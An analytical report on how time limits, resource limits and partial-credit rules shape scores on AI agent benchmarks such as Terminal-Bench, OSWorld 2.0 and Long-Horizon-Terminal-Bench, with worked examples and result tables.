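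Researchers who don't submit to the leaderboard can choose any time limit. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave agents five hours per attempt on version 2.1 and compared its scores with its own baseline and with the official leaderboard. The leaderboard comparison doesn't show whether any improvement comes from a better agent or a longer limit.

When Terminal-Bench's maintainers released version 2.1 in May 2026, they reported that eight tasks in version 2.0 had time limits too short for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. They raised the limits that were too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the checking program needed. But the reference solution is already written, so its running time includes no time for thinking. If it needs ten minutes to compile a program, the rule guarantees only fifteen, which leaves an agent five minutes to read the task, decide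 what to do and correct its mistakes.

Time-outs stayed common after the repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that they account for more than half of the failed runs on version 2.1, and for about 68% with some scaffolds.

### How speed enters the score

The time an agent takes is roughly the sum, over its steps, of three parts:

time ≈ sum of (wᵢ + oᵢ / v + cᵢ),

where wᵢ is the wait before the model starts to reply at step i, oᵢ is the number of tokens it writes, v is its speed in tokens per second, and cᵢ is the time its command takes to run.

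Suppose an agent has 15 minutes, the median limit in version 2.0, and takes 50 steps. It waits two seconds for each reply to begin and spends five minutes in total running commands. That leaves 500 seconds for writing, enough for 30,000 tokens at 60 tokens per second or 100,000 at 200 per second. If the server is busy and each wait grows to eight seconds, these totals fall to 12,000 and 40,000. A machine that ran the commands twice as fast would leave more time for writing, and neither change has anything to do with what the models know.

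Scaffolds differ in speed too. In an earlier version of *Benchmarks as Software*, OpenAI models scored up to 29.9 points lower in a scaffold called Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. With more time, the gap of about 20 points for GPT-5.4 closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Each comparison used the same model in both scaffolds, so most of the gap came from how much an agent could get done before the time limit. Anyone reading only the standard scores would have concluded that Codex helped the models solve tasks they couldn't solve in Terminus-2.

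As of version 3.0, Terminal-Bench tells the agent its time limit, so evaluators can't use runs with a five-hour limit to work out how the agent would score under a one-hour limit.

### Memory and processors

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on how much the machine running a test affects the score. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors mostly unrelated to the model. The cause was how Anthropic enforced limits on memory and processors. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own allotment of both. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its allotment, while the provider used for the leaderboard tolerated a brief excess.

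Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six set-ups, from strictly enforced resource limits to none, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the task's specification | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

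Tripling the resources prevented most of the errors but hardly changed the success rate. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, so at least in this case, counting them as failures made almost no difference.

Increasing resources beyond three times the specification helped agents solve more tasks. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from an error had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise must have come from agents using approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out. For example, one task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore favours models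 that happen to start with the lighter approach.

Six points is a large gap on a leaderboard where a few points often separate the top models, but chance can produce a gap that large between two single runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic's low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for its gap. But the effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

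The experiment didn't vary time limits or latency, the delay before a model replies. Anthropic notes that time limits start to matter in some configurations, and that its pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows replies. Anthropic hadn't measured this variation, and it recommends running a benchmark at several times on several days. Repeated runs would average out temporary slowdowns, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of a model whose servers are always fast.

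*Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of notes on the benchmark, describes a later run in which Claude Mythos Preview scored 82%. The run guaranteed its containers the specified resources and let them use up to three times as much, as Anthropic had suggested, but kept the same time limits.

Version 4.0 of the benchmark also changed the time limits. Like Anthropic, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with generous limits to find a setting that no longer affected the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and also reached the limit on the length of a single reply. A limit that doesn't affect most models can still hold back one that writes several times as much.

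In June 2026 Terminal-Bench introduced Terminal-Bench Challenges, three large programming projects with no limit on time or resources. In early trials the agents still stopped after 12 hours. In one trial, Claude Fable 5 passed 96.4% of the tests for one version of a graphics standard and 20.5% of the tests for the next. More hours might not have helped much, since the team saw agents stop making progress after a while and refuse to discard large parts of their code. A score at 12 hours doesn't show whether more time would have helped.

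### Two models under four limits

The choice of limit can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose models A and B can both solve a long task. A needs 800 steps and writes 2 million tokens at 200 per second, finishing in 2 hours 47 minutes. B needs 300 steps and writes 1.2 million tokens at 60 per second, finishing in 5 hours 33 minutes. For simplicity, suppose also that commands take no time and that the provider charges only for output tokens, at $10 per million for A and $20 per million for B.

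| Limit | A needs | B needs | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 h 47 min | 5 h 33 min | A |
| 1.5 million tokens | 2 million | 1.2 million | B |
| 22 dollars | 20 dollars | 24 dollars | A |
| 500 steps | 800 | 300 | B |

A time limit ranks the models by tokens divided by speed, and a money limit ranks them by tokens multiplied by price. With a step limit, the ranking depends on how much a model does in each step. Only the token limit compares the amount of text directly, and model A would fail under it despite finishing in half the time and costing less.

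Some of these quantities can change while the model stays the same. If B's provider moved it to servers that generate 84 tokens per second, B would finish in 3 hours 58 minutes, within the time limit. If the price of A rose by a fifth, A would cost 24 dollars and exceed the spending limit. If both models also had to wait 90 minutes for a program to compile, A would need 4 hours 17 minutes, and both models would exceed the 4-hour limit.

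Real models show the same split. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. Sol was about 40% cheaper and used about half as many tokens, but it took more steps. A tighter token limit would therefore tend to lower Fable 5's score first, while a tighter step limit would tend to lower Sol's. The two ran in different scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference.

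*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed that complication by running 15 models in the same scaffold. On a set of online shopping tasks, two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, scored within two points of each other, but Llama took 5 times as many steps, read about 15 times as many tokens and ran 8 times as long.

### When a time limit is the right test

Defenders of time limits can reply that speed and cost are part of what makes an agent useful. A developer waiting for a repair would rather have the faster of two agents, even if both would eventually succeed. A time limit is therefore the right test for a buyer with a deadline.

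This argument works only if the limit is the buyer's own deadline and the agent runs on the service the buyer would use. A fifteen-minute limit based on a task author's experience isn't anybody's deadline. The result also goes out of date when the provider changes its servers. And pass-or-fail scoring at four hours gives the same score to an agent that finishes in ten minutes and one that finishes with a minute to spare.

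A test of whether B could ever break into a computer network shouldn't have a time limit, because an attacker could leave B running overnight or rent faster hardware. Speed would matter if the defenders were likely to notice the attack within a few hours, but then the time limit should match their reaction time.

Evaluators can instead set a limit that few runs reach and report speed separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes the time, cost and tokens per task beside each model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It calculates time by dividing output tokens by output speed, which leaves out the time that commands take to run. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives Terminal-Bench a third of the weight in an overall score and counts only whether runs pass or fail.

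### People run out of time too

Studies of human workers have the same problem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents help people with work similar to the tasks in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must run the code of published research and reproduce its results. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers from machine learning and social science, people worked alone or with an agent for at most three hours per paper. Those with an agent took less than half as long. But a fifth of the people working alone had not finished after three hours, while everyone with an agent had, so the paper describes its estimate of the speed-up as probably too low.

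Suppose ten people work alone with a three-hour limit. Eight finish in two hours on average, and two reach the limit. If the researchers count those two as three hours each, the average is 2.2 hours. If the two would have needed six hours each, the true average is 2.8 hours. If people with an agent average 1.1 hours, the measured speed-up is 2.0 and the true one is about 2.5. Dropping the two unfinished sessions would make the error worse, because the average for people working alone would fall to 2.0 hours and the measured speed-up to 1.8.

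On Terminal-Bench, a time limit lowers the score of a slow agent. In this comparison of people with and without an agent, it lowers the estimated benefit of the agent, because only people without one ran out of time. Some of them might never have finished, and so would have no completion time to average. The share who finished within three hours avoids this problem. It was about 80% without an agent and 100% with one.

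### Predicting how long success takes

A user might want to know how long to let an agent run, rather than how many tasks it solves within a limit. Lotan and colleagues propose a way to estimate how long is needed when many past runs were cut off. They measure an agent's time-to-success in interactions rather than hours, so server speed doesn't affect it. Before each task, their method predicts an upper bound, such as 40 interactions. They aim for the agent to succeed within the bound on, say, 90% of tasks.

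A statistical model makes the first prediction from the task description, and the method then adjusts later bounds according to how earlier ones turned out. If the agent needed more interactions than the bound, later bounds go up. If the bound held, they come down a little. The rule is

τ(next) = τ + η(α − e),

where e is 1 if the bound was too low and 0 if it held, α is the share of misses the user accepts (here 0.1), and η sets the size of the adjustment. A smaller τ produces larger bounds.

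If a run stopped before it reached the bound, e is unknown. Counting every such run as a miss would push the bounds far too high, and ignoring unobserved misses would leave them too low. Lotan and colleagues therefore continue some of the stopped runs, chosen at random with a known probability. They suggest that a company could do this with its employees' unfinished runs, in a copy of the environment where the agent can't disturb anyone's work.

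Suppose the bound is too low for 12 of 100 tasks, and the company continues a random quarter of the runs as far as their bounds. It can expect to see 3 of the 12 misses. Each run had a one-in-four chance of being continued, so the method counts each observed miss as four, which gives the right total of 12. This weighting depends on the random choice, because if the company continued only the runs that looked promising, the misses it saw would not represent the ones it didn't see.

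The weighted count is right on average but unstable, since seeing 1 miss would give an estimate of 4 and seeing 5 would give 20. The method therefore also adds a predicted chance of a miss for each run that nobody continued. If the prediction is 10%, the method adds 0.1 for each of these runs and subtracts 0.3 for each continued run. These amounts make the prediction's errors cancel out on average, so a bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. For each task, the method also chooses the probability of continuing a run, to keep the bounds close to the 90% target without exceeding an average budget per task.

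In experiments on software engineering, questions that require looking up documents, and instruction following, the method came closer to its target than a baseline and gave tighter bounds. The guarantee applies to the average over a series of tasks, so the bound could fail regularly on one kind of task and still meet the target overall.

This method would need some changes to work on Terminal-Bench. It checks after every interaction whether the agent has succeeded, while Terminal-Bench's checking program runs only after the agent stops, as *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) describes. Also, if an agent would never solve 30% of the tasks, no finite bound can hold for 90% of them. The best models solved about a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, so a 90% bound could exist only if more interactions would have turned most of their failures into successes.

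## Credit for unfinished work in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long office and desktop tasks released in June 2026, gives credit for unfinished work, unlike Terminal-Bench. It reports both the share of tasks each model completed and the average partial credit it earned. The best model in the first round of tests completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the credit.

Partial-credit schemes differ in how much credit they give for each intermediate result and whether an agent keeps credit for work it later undoes. Two benchmarks from 2024 made different choices.

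### Progress rates and reserved credit

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, tested language models on nine kinds of task, from household chores in a text-based world to web browsing. In the hardest environments most models had success rates near zero, so a binary score couldn't separate a slightly better model from a slightly worse one. The team therefore split tasks into subgoals, labelled them by hand, and calculated a progress rate after each step t:

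r(t) = max over i ≤ t of [ (1/K) × sum over k of f(sᵢ, gₖ) ],

where sᵢ is the state of the environment after step i, K is the number of subgoals, and f is 1 if the state matches subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. The formula keeps the highest match reached so far, so the progress rate never falls. Where the team could compare the current state with the goal directly, as with a spreadsheet, it used a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of subgoals.

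One AgentBoard task is to clean an egg and put it in the microwave. It has four subgoals: open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink, and put it in the microwave. An agent that opens the fridge and then wanders around the kitchen until its budget runs out has a progress rate of 0.25.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks, in which agents browse internal websites, write code and message simulated colleagues. Each checkpoint earns points according to how much it matters to the task. The partial score is

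S(partial) = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S(full),

where S(full) is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns nine points out of ten scores 0.45, and one that earns all ten scores 1. The last point is therefore worth 0.55, more than the other nine together. Xu and colleagues chose this rule to reward progress while still giving agents a strong incentive to finish.

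The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. Solving the partial-score formula for points gives an average of 48.3% of the points per task, and about 26% on the tasks it failed. The same runs could therefore be reported as 30%, 39% or 48%, depending on the measure.

### How OSWorld 2.0 scores a run

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the first OSWorld. In one task, before submitting an expense claim, the agent must read the reimbursement guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, check it against bank records, react to an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Agents could take up to 500 steps in the main tests, and the team also tried limits of 150 and 300.

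Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints. When the run ends, a program compares the final state of the computer and its websites with all of them, whatever order the agent worked in. If T is the last step and the weights wₖ add up to 1, the partial score is

partial = sum over k of wₖ × f(s_T, gₖ),

and the binary score is 1 only if the agent earned full credit. The sum looks much like AgentBoard's, but without the maximum over earlier steps, so an agent loses the credit for anything that it has undone by the end.

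Ordinary code does most of the checking. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers yes-or-no questions that code can't, such as whether the wording of an email suits the situation. These answers account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. On 60 test states from 20 tasks, Sonnet agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the checkpoints. At that error rate, its mistakes would move the average partial score by about 0.2 points at most. They matter more for the binary score, where one wrong rejection marks a completed task as a failure.

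To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose an agent is filling in a travel claim with ten equally weighted checkpoints. By step 150, eight of its entries are correct. The agent then changes the destination, and the form clears three of those eight entries. The budget runs out at step 200.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest so far (AgentBoard) | 8/10 | 0.8 |
| Final state (OSWorld 2.0, partial) | 5/10 | 0.5 |
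| Half reserved for completion (TheAgentCompany) | 0.5 × 5/10 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.25 |
| Binary | Not all ten correct | 0 |

The score of 0.25 assumes that the checks test the finished form. Some of TheAgentCompany's checks instead test the record of the run, such as which pages the agent visited. If the three lost entries had earned their points that way, the score would be 0.5 × 8/10 = 0.4.

AgentBoard's rule gives credit for three entries that are no longer in the form. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can find the right details at all. The final-state score measures what the user gets, which is a form with five correct entries. But it can be misleading if the agent cleared the entries on purpose and was about to fill them in again. With fifty more steps, the agent might have raised the score to 1 or cleared the rest of the form.

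Under a limit of 150 steps, the same run would have scored 0.8 on OSWorld's partial rule, so the larger budget lowers the score. An evaluator therefore can't get partial scores for smaller budgets from one long run, as McFadyen and colleagues did for their success curves, unless the scaffold saves the computer's state along the way. An evaluator can do so under the highest-so-far rule, because an agent never loses credit.

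### Two scores for the same runs

These results are for the 500-step limit in the June release. Some models could send several actions in one step ("batched"), and others only one. The last column comes from subtracting the share of tasks completed, which earn full credit, from the partial-credit score and dividing the result by the share of tasks not completed.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary | Partial | Average credit on incomplete tasks |
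|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

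Part of the gap between the columns arises because an agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, it would earn 95% partial credit on average but complete only 25% of the tasks (0.95^27). Real checkpoints aren't independent. If they were, Opus 4.8 would complete almost no tasks with its 54.8% partial credit, so it must do some tasks almost perfectly and others badly.

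The two scores also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of the batched Opus 4.7 on partial credit, but Opus 4.7 completed five or six more tasks out of 108. Yuan and colleagues conclude that extra computation mostly raises partial credit rather than completion. I don't think their comparison of GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 supports this. Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit, but 7.6 points higher on the binary score. Their claim that the Claude models' advantage lies in turning progress into finished tasks is better supported.

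Task length had a much clearer effect. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the plotted models completed any task longer than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high.

On these long tasks, agents stopped too early far more often than they ran out of steps or time. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label four models' runs by what went wrong, with people checking the labels, and a run could have several labels. In 75% to 83% of runs, depending on the model, the agent stopped or declared the task complete while important work remained or without checking enough. The limit on steps or time substantially held back 31.5% of MiniMax M3's runs, 24.1% of Opus 4.7's and 12.0% of Sonnet 4.6's, but only one of GPT-5.5's 108 runs.

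So most of the partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 goes to runs that the agent ended itself. A larger step budget wouldn't have changed those runs, and GPT-5.5's completion rate stayed near 14% with budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps. By contrast, Opus 4.7's completion rate would have risen from 14% to about 38% if all 26 of its runs with that label had ended in success.

Long runs weren't necessarily close to success either. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a computer-use model from the Qwen team, gives an average of 219 steps for all of the model's OSWorld 2.0 runs and 186 for those that earned any credit, so the runs that earned nothing must have been longer on average.

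### Why 72.6% is not comparable with 20.6%

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 72.6% is a partial score, so the comparable June figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%. Comparing it with 20.6% would wrongly suggest that agents became more than three times as good in one summer.

Even those two figures cover different tasks. OpenAI tested Astra on the benchmark's offline subset, which contains 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore new environments. The other 26 need the external internet, according to *OpenGCUA* (2026), a paper on open computer-use agents. Astra's score on the full set would have been 55% if it had earned nothing on those 26 tasks and 79% if it had earned full credit on all of them.

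The tasks may have changed too. Yuan and colleagues ran their June tests on the 24 June release, while the 82-task subset belongs to the 8 August release. They warn that fixes to tasks, websites or system images can affect scores, and advise comparing results only within one release.

In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a Microsoft-led team, ran Astra on all 108 tasks of the August release. They used their own interface, HCU, which lets an agent run code, read the labels that applications provide for screen readers, and click on the screen. Astra earned 72.37% partial credit and completed 32.40% of the tasks. That completion rate is the closest available counterpart to June's 20.6%, but the two figures come from different releases and different interfaces.

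| Model and set-up | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's result on the offline subset | Not reported | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with CUA Driver, another interface | 31.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with HCU | 32.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with HCU | 35.2% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, official leaderboard | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's figures | 32.0% | 66.9% |
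| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's figures | 42.8% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's figures | 48.7% | 81.8% |

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers another family of computer-use agents, cites an Anthropic system card for the figures for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The two models are one point apart on partial credit and six points apart on completion. Replacing CUA Driver with HCU raised Astra's partial score by 3.55 points but its binary score by only 0.90, less than one task in 108. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, *RSIAgent* scored higher than Astra on partial credit but completed fewer tasks, 50.75% against 52.24%.

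Partial credit makes agents look more capable than a completion rate does, but it can make their progress look slower. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the partial score rose by about half, while the completion rate more than doubled. Somebody trying to impress customers would therefore prefer to report the partial score, while the growth in completion rate would better suit a warning about the pace of progress.

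Since a completed task earns full credit, the completion rate can't exceed the partial score. A partial score of 72.6% is therefore consistent with any completion rate from 0 to 72.6%, and several developers publish only partial scores. For example, the NorthCUA agents' 30.5% and 56.4% on OSWorld 2.0 are partial scores published without completion rates. Labels aren't always reliable either. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* mentions a figure of 79.5 that is labeled a success rate in a table in its source but described as partial progress in the source's text.

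### Checklists that a model writes

Writing and auditing 27 checkpoints for each of 108 tasks takes a lot of work. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (August 2026), Qin, Yin and Wang tried to add partial credit to benchmarks that have only a pass-or-fail test. They wanted to measure the effect of skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can consult during a task. A skill might improve an agent's work without turning a failure into a pass, and a binary score would not show that improvement.

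The rules for a valid checklist item were the same for every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied them to each task's instructions and official test program. It wasn't given any runs or a reference solution, so it couldn't tailor the list to what agents had done or to one way of solving the task. Every item must quote the instructions word for word, and a script rejects any item that misquotes them or refers to a test that doesn't exist. For the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark of tool use, this produced 713 items. Existing tests covered 82.3% of them, new code could check another 14.9%, and 2.8% needed judgement.

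A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the record of a run and marks each item yes, no or undecided. It may count only tool outputs and file contents as evidence, and ignores what the agent claims to have done. The score is

score = yes / (yes + no),

so undecided items count neither for nor against the agent. In a variant, a script then adds the official result as one more item. A failed run whose log supports all nine items on a list scores 9/10, or 0.9.

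For the travel claim, this variant gives 5/11 (0.45) if the record shows that the form lost three entries, and 8/11 (0.73) if it shows the eight correct entries but not the loss. Adding one item also limits a failed run's score much less than TheAgentCompany's rule, which keeps every failed run below 0.5. A failed run can still score up to 0.80 with four checklist items and up to 0.94 with fifteen.

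To test whether the scores match people's views of progress, Qin and colleagues asked five annotators to judge 96 runs on 12 tasks without seeing the official results. When annotators preferred one of two runs on the same task, the checklist score matched their preference 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a model that gave each run a single overall mark. The checklist score's rank correlation with the annotators' progress ratings was only 0.38, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.63. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (0.466, where 1 is perfect agreement). This explains some but not all of the weak correlation, since a score that tracked progress perfectly could still have reached about 0.7 against ratings this noisy.

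The annotators, who read only the logs, also had trouble telling success from failure. They gave an average of 8.86 out of 10 to runs that had passed the official test and 7.88 to runs that had failed it. The score's agreement with the annotators shows that it captures how the work looks from the log, which is often not enough to tell whether the final file is right.

Qin and colleagues then compared 1,946 pairs of runs with the same task, model and scaffold, where the agent had a skill in only one run of each pair. In two pairs from a task about analysing sales data, all four runs failed the official test. The run with the skill scored 0.478 higher in one pair and 0.278 lower in the other. A binary score would show no effect in either pair.

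Both runs failed in 879 of the pairs. With the skill, the score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Qin and colleagues read this as evidence of improvements and setbacks that binary scores hide. It may be, but an agent's score also varies from one attempt to the next without any skill, which would also produce rises and falls in nearly equal numbers. They chose 0.10 because it was well above their measurement noise, which they put at 0.037. If that figure comes from scoring the same run twice, as in their other reliability tests, it doesn't include the variation between attempts. Several runs with the skill and several without, instead of one of each, would show how much of the difference the skill caused.

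The method worked less well where the logs contained little evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge marked 42.1% of the items undecided, and in 58 of 74 pairs the successful and the unsuccessful run got the same score. On Terminal-Bench, the successful run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs and lower in only two.

### Objections to partial credit

Critics of partial credit can object that the weights are arbitrary. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that collect and present information from the web, gives each run four scores, which makes the effect of the weights easy to calculate. Suppose a task has three checkpoints. One has eight checks, and the agent passes six of them. The other two have one check each, and the agent passes one of the two.

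| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | No | 0 |
| Share of checkpoints entirely correct | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Average share correct within each checkpoint | (0.75 + 1 + 0)/3 | 0.58 |
| Share of all checks correct | 7/10 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the large checkpoint has eight times the weight of each of the others, just because somebody divided it into eight checks. To address this problem, TheAgentCompany sets points according to a checkpoint's importance, and OSWorld has two people do each task and confirm that the weights are balanced. Ma and colleagues relabelled the subgoals of ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks, because the originals were too few and unevenly weighted. Other evaluators weight everything equally, as when they count the completed steps of a simulated network attack. Reasonable people would choose different weights, but reporting several scores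 side by side at least lets readers see how much the results depend on that choice.

Another objection is that the early checkpoints are easy. Opening a fridge earns a quarter of the credit for the egg task but is much less than a quarter of the difficulty. One of TheAgentCompany's software tasks gives credit for copying a code repository, which takes a single command, before the agent has to build the program and start a server. If easy checkpoints come first, an agent may score 50% without reaching the hard part.

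OSWorld's designers say they checked whether each checkpoint represents meaningful progress. Scoring the final state also removes some easy credit, since opening a page usually leaves nothing to check. But their results suggest that much of the credit is still fairly easy to get. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% with about 37,000 output tokens per task, while Opus 4.8 used six times as many and earned only about five percentage points more.

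Other benchmarks use different scoring formulas. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, a checkpoint can have prerequisites, and it fails if any of them fails. If two of the five surviving entries in the travel claim depended on one of the lost ones, the score would drop from 0.5 to 0.3. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, sets the whole score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement, so an agent that approves the wrong loan gets no credit for paperwork it did well. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long command-line tasks, counts a run as a pass if its partial credit is above a threshold. *AutomationBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, gives no partial credit, though its designers look at how close models came.

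Checkpoints can also be written for only one way of solving the task. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each goal had a single sequence of subgoals. Agents could still take detours, but an agent that found a different route to the goal could miss subgoals. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which builds on TheAgentCompany, gives an agent with a correct final deliverable credit for earlier checkpoints that the program failed to detect, such as reading the input files. This doesn't help an agent whose budget runs out before it produces the deliverable, so an unusual approach can still lose points in a cut-off run.

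OSWorld 2.0 scores only the final state, which is the best reply to this objection. Two people completed each task independently, several strong agents then attempted it, and the designers revised the checks when the agents found unexpected valid solutions. But looser checks can accept wrong solutions. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the stops along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route.

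The audits didn't remove every dispute about the scores. When GPT-5.5 labelled the failures, it marked 31% to 43% of each model's runs as possible mismatches between what the agent had apparently achieved and what the environment or scoring program recorded. That label also covers expired logins and websites that reset themselves, so it doesn't mean that a third of the scores are wrong. The label is still more common than running out of steps for every model except MiniMax M3, for which the two are about equal.

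## Time-outs and early stopping on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

On OSWorld 2.0, agents often stopped before they had finished, and few of the best models' runs hit the step limit. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks released in July 2026, most failed runs timed out. The team that designed it, led by researchers at Tencent, recorded why each run ended and how much of the task the agent had done by then. These figures help separate the failures that a larger budget might fix from those it can't.

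### Tasks and scores

Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2026) object in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* that a binary score treats an agent that fails at the last step like one that fails at the first. They kept Terminal-Bench's format, in which an agent works in a container by typing commands, but split each task into subtasks. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of long programming tasks, makes a similar criticism of Terminal-Bench.

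The 46 tasks fall into nine categories. In one, the agent repairs a program that measures floods from satellite images. In another, it acts as outside counsel on four legal matters with about 600 documents, and in a third it plays Super Mario Bros through a game server. When the run ends, a program inside the container checks the files, outputs and test results, and gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1. The score for the run is

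R = (sum over k of wₖ × rₖ) / (sum over k of wₖ),

where the weights wₖ are usually equal. Some subtasks are all-or-nothing, such as passing every test. Others earn credit for coming close, for example when the agent reproduces a published result with a small error. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder or altered inputs, so an agent that only makes the visible examples work earns little.

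The team set the difficulty by running one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, repeatedly for up to 90 minutes and adjusting the tasks until they were hard but still solvable in principle. The team kept 46 of its 120 candidate tasks. Ninety minutes then became the limit for every model, so the many time-outs partly result from how the tasks were designed.

### Results of the July tests

The team ran 17 models once on each task. Sixteen used the Terminus-2 scaffold and GPT-5.3 Codex used OpenAI's Codex. The average run took 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes, and cost $10.8. A run passed if R was at least 0.95. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average over all models was 6.4%.

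| Model | Tasks passed (of 46) | Pass rate | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 28.3% | 0.51 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1 | 2.2% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.2% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0% | 0.10 |

Grok 4.5 earned about half the available credit while passing just over a quarter of the tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but earned almost as much credit as GPT-5.4, and its best run scored 0.94.

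Of the 782 runs, 50 passed, 241 scored below 0.05 and 491 scored in between. Ninety of those 491 scored from 0.75 up to 0.95, so near misses were almost twice as common as passes.

### Why the failed runs ended

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by stop reason.

| Stop reason | Failed runs | Mean R, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 minutes ran out | 518 | 0.10 to 0.35 |
| The agent stopped by itself | 124 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
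| Technical fault | 18 | Not reported |

These add up to 660, but 17 models with 50 passes in total should have 732 failed runs. The difference of 72 is exactly the number of runs that Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed together. The paper's conclusion also still describes 15 models, with GPT-5.5 as the strongest. The breakdown therefore almost certainly leaves out Grok 4.5, the best-performing model.

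For the other 15 models, the counts give a range like the one for the hundred imaginary runs. These models passed 30 of 690 runs, or 4.3%, and would have passed 79% if every run that timed out had eventually passed. The 124 failed runs that the agents ended themselves would have failed under any time limit.

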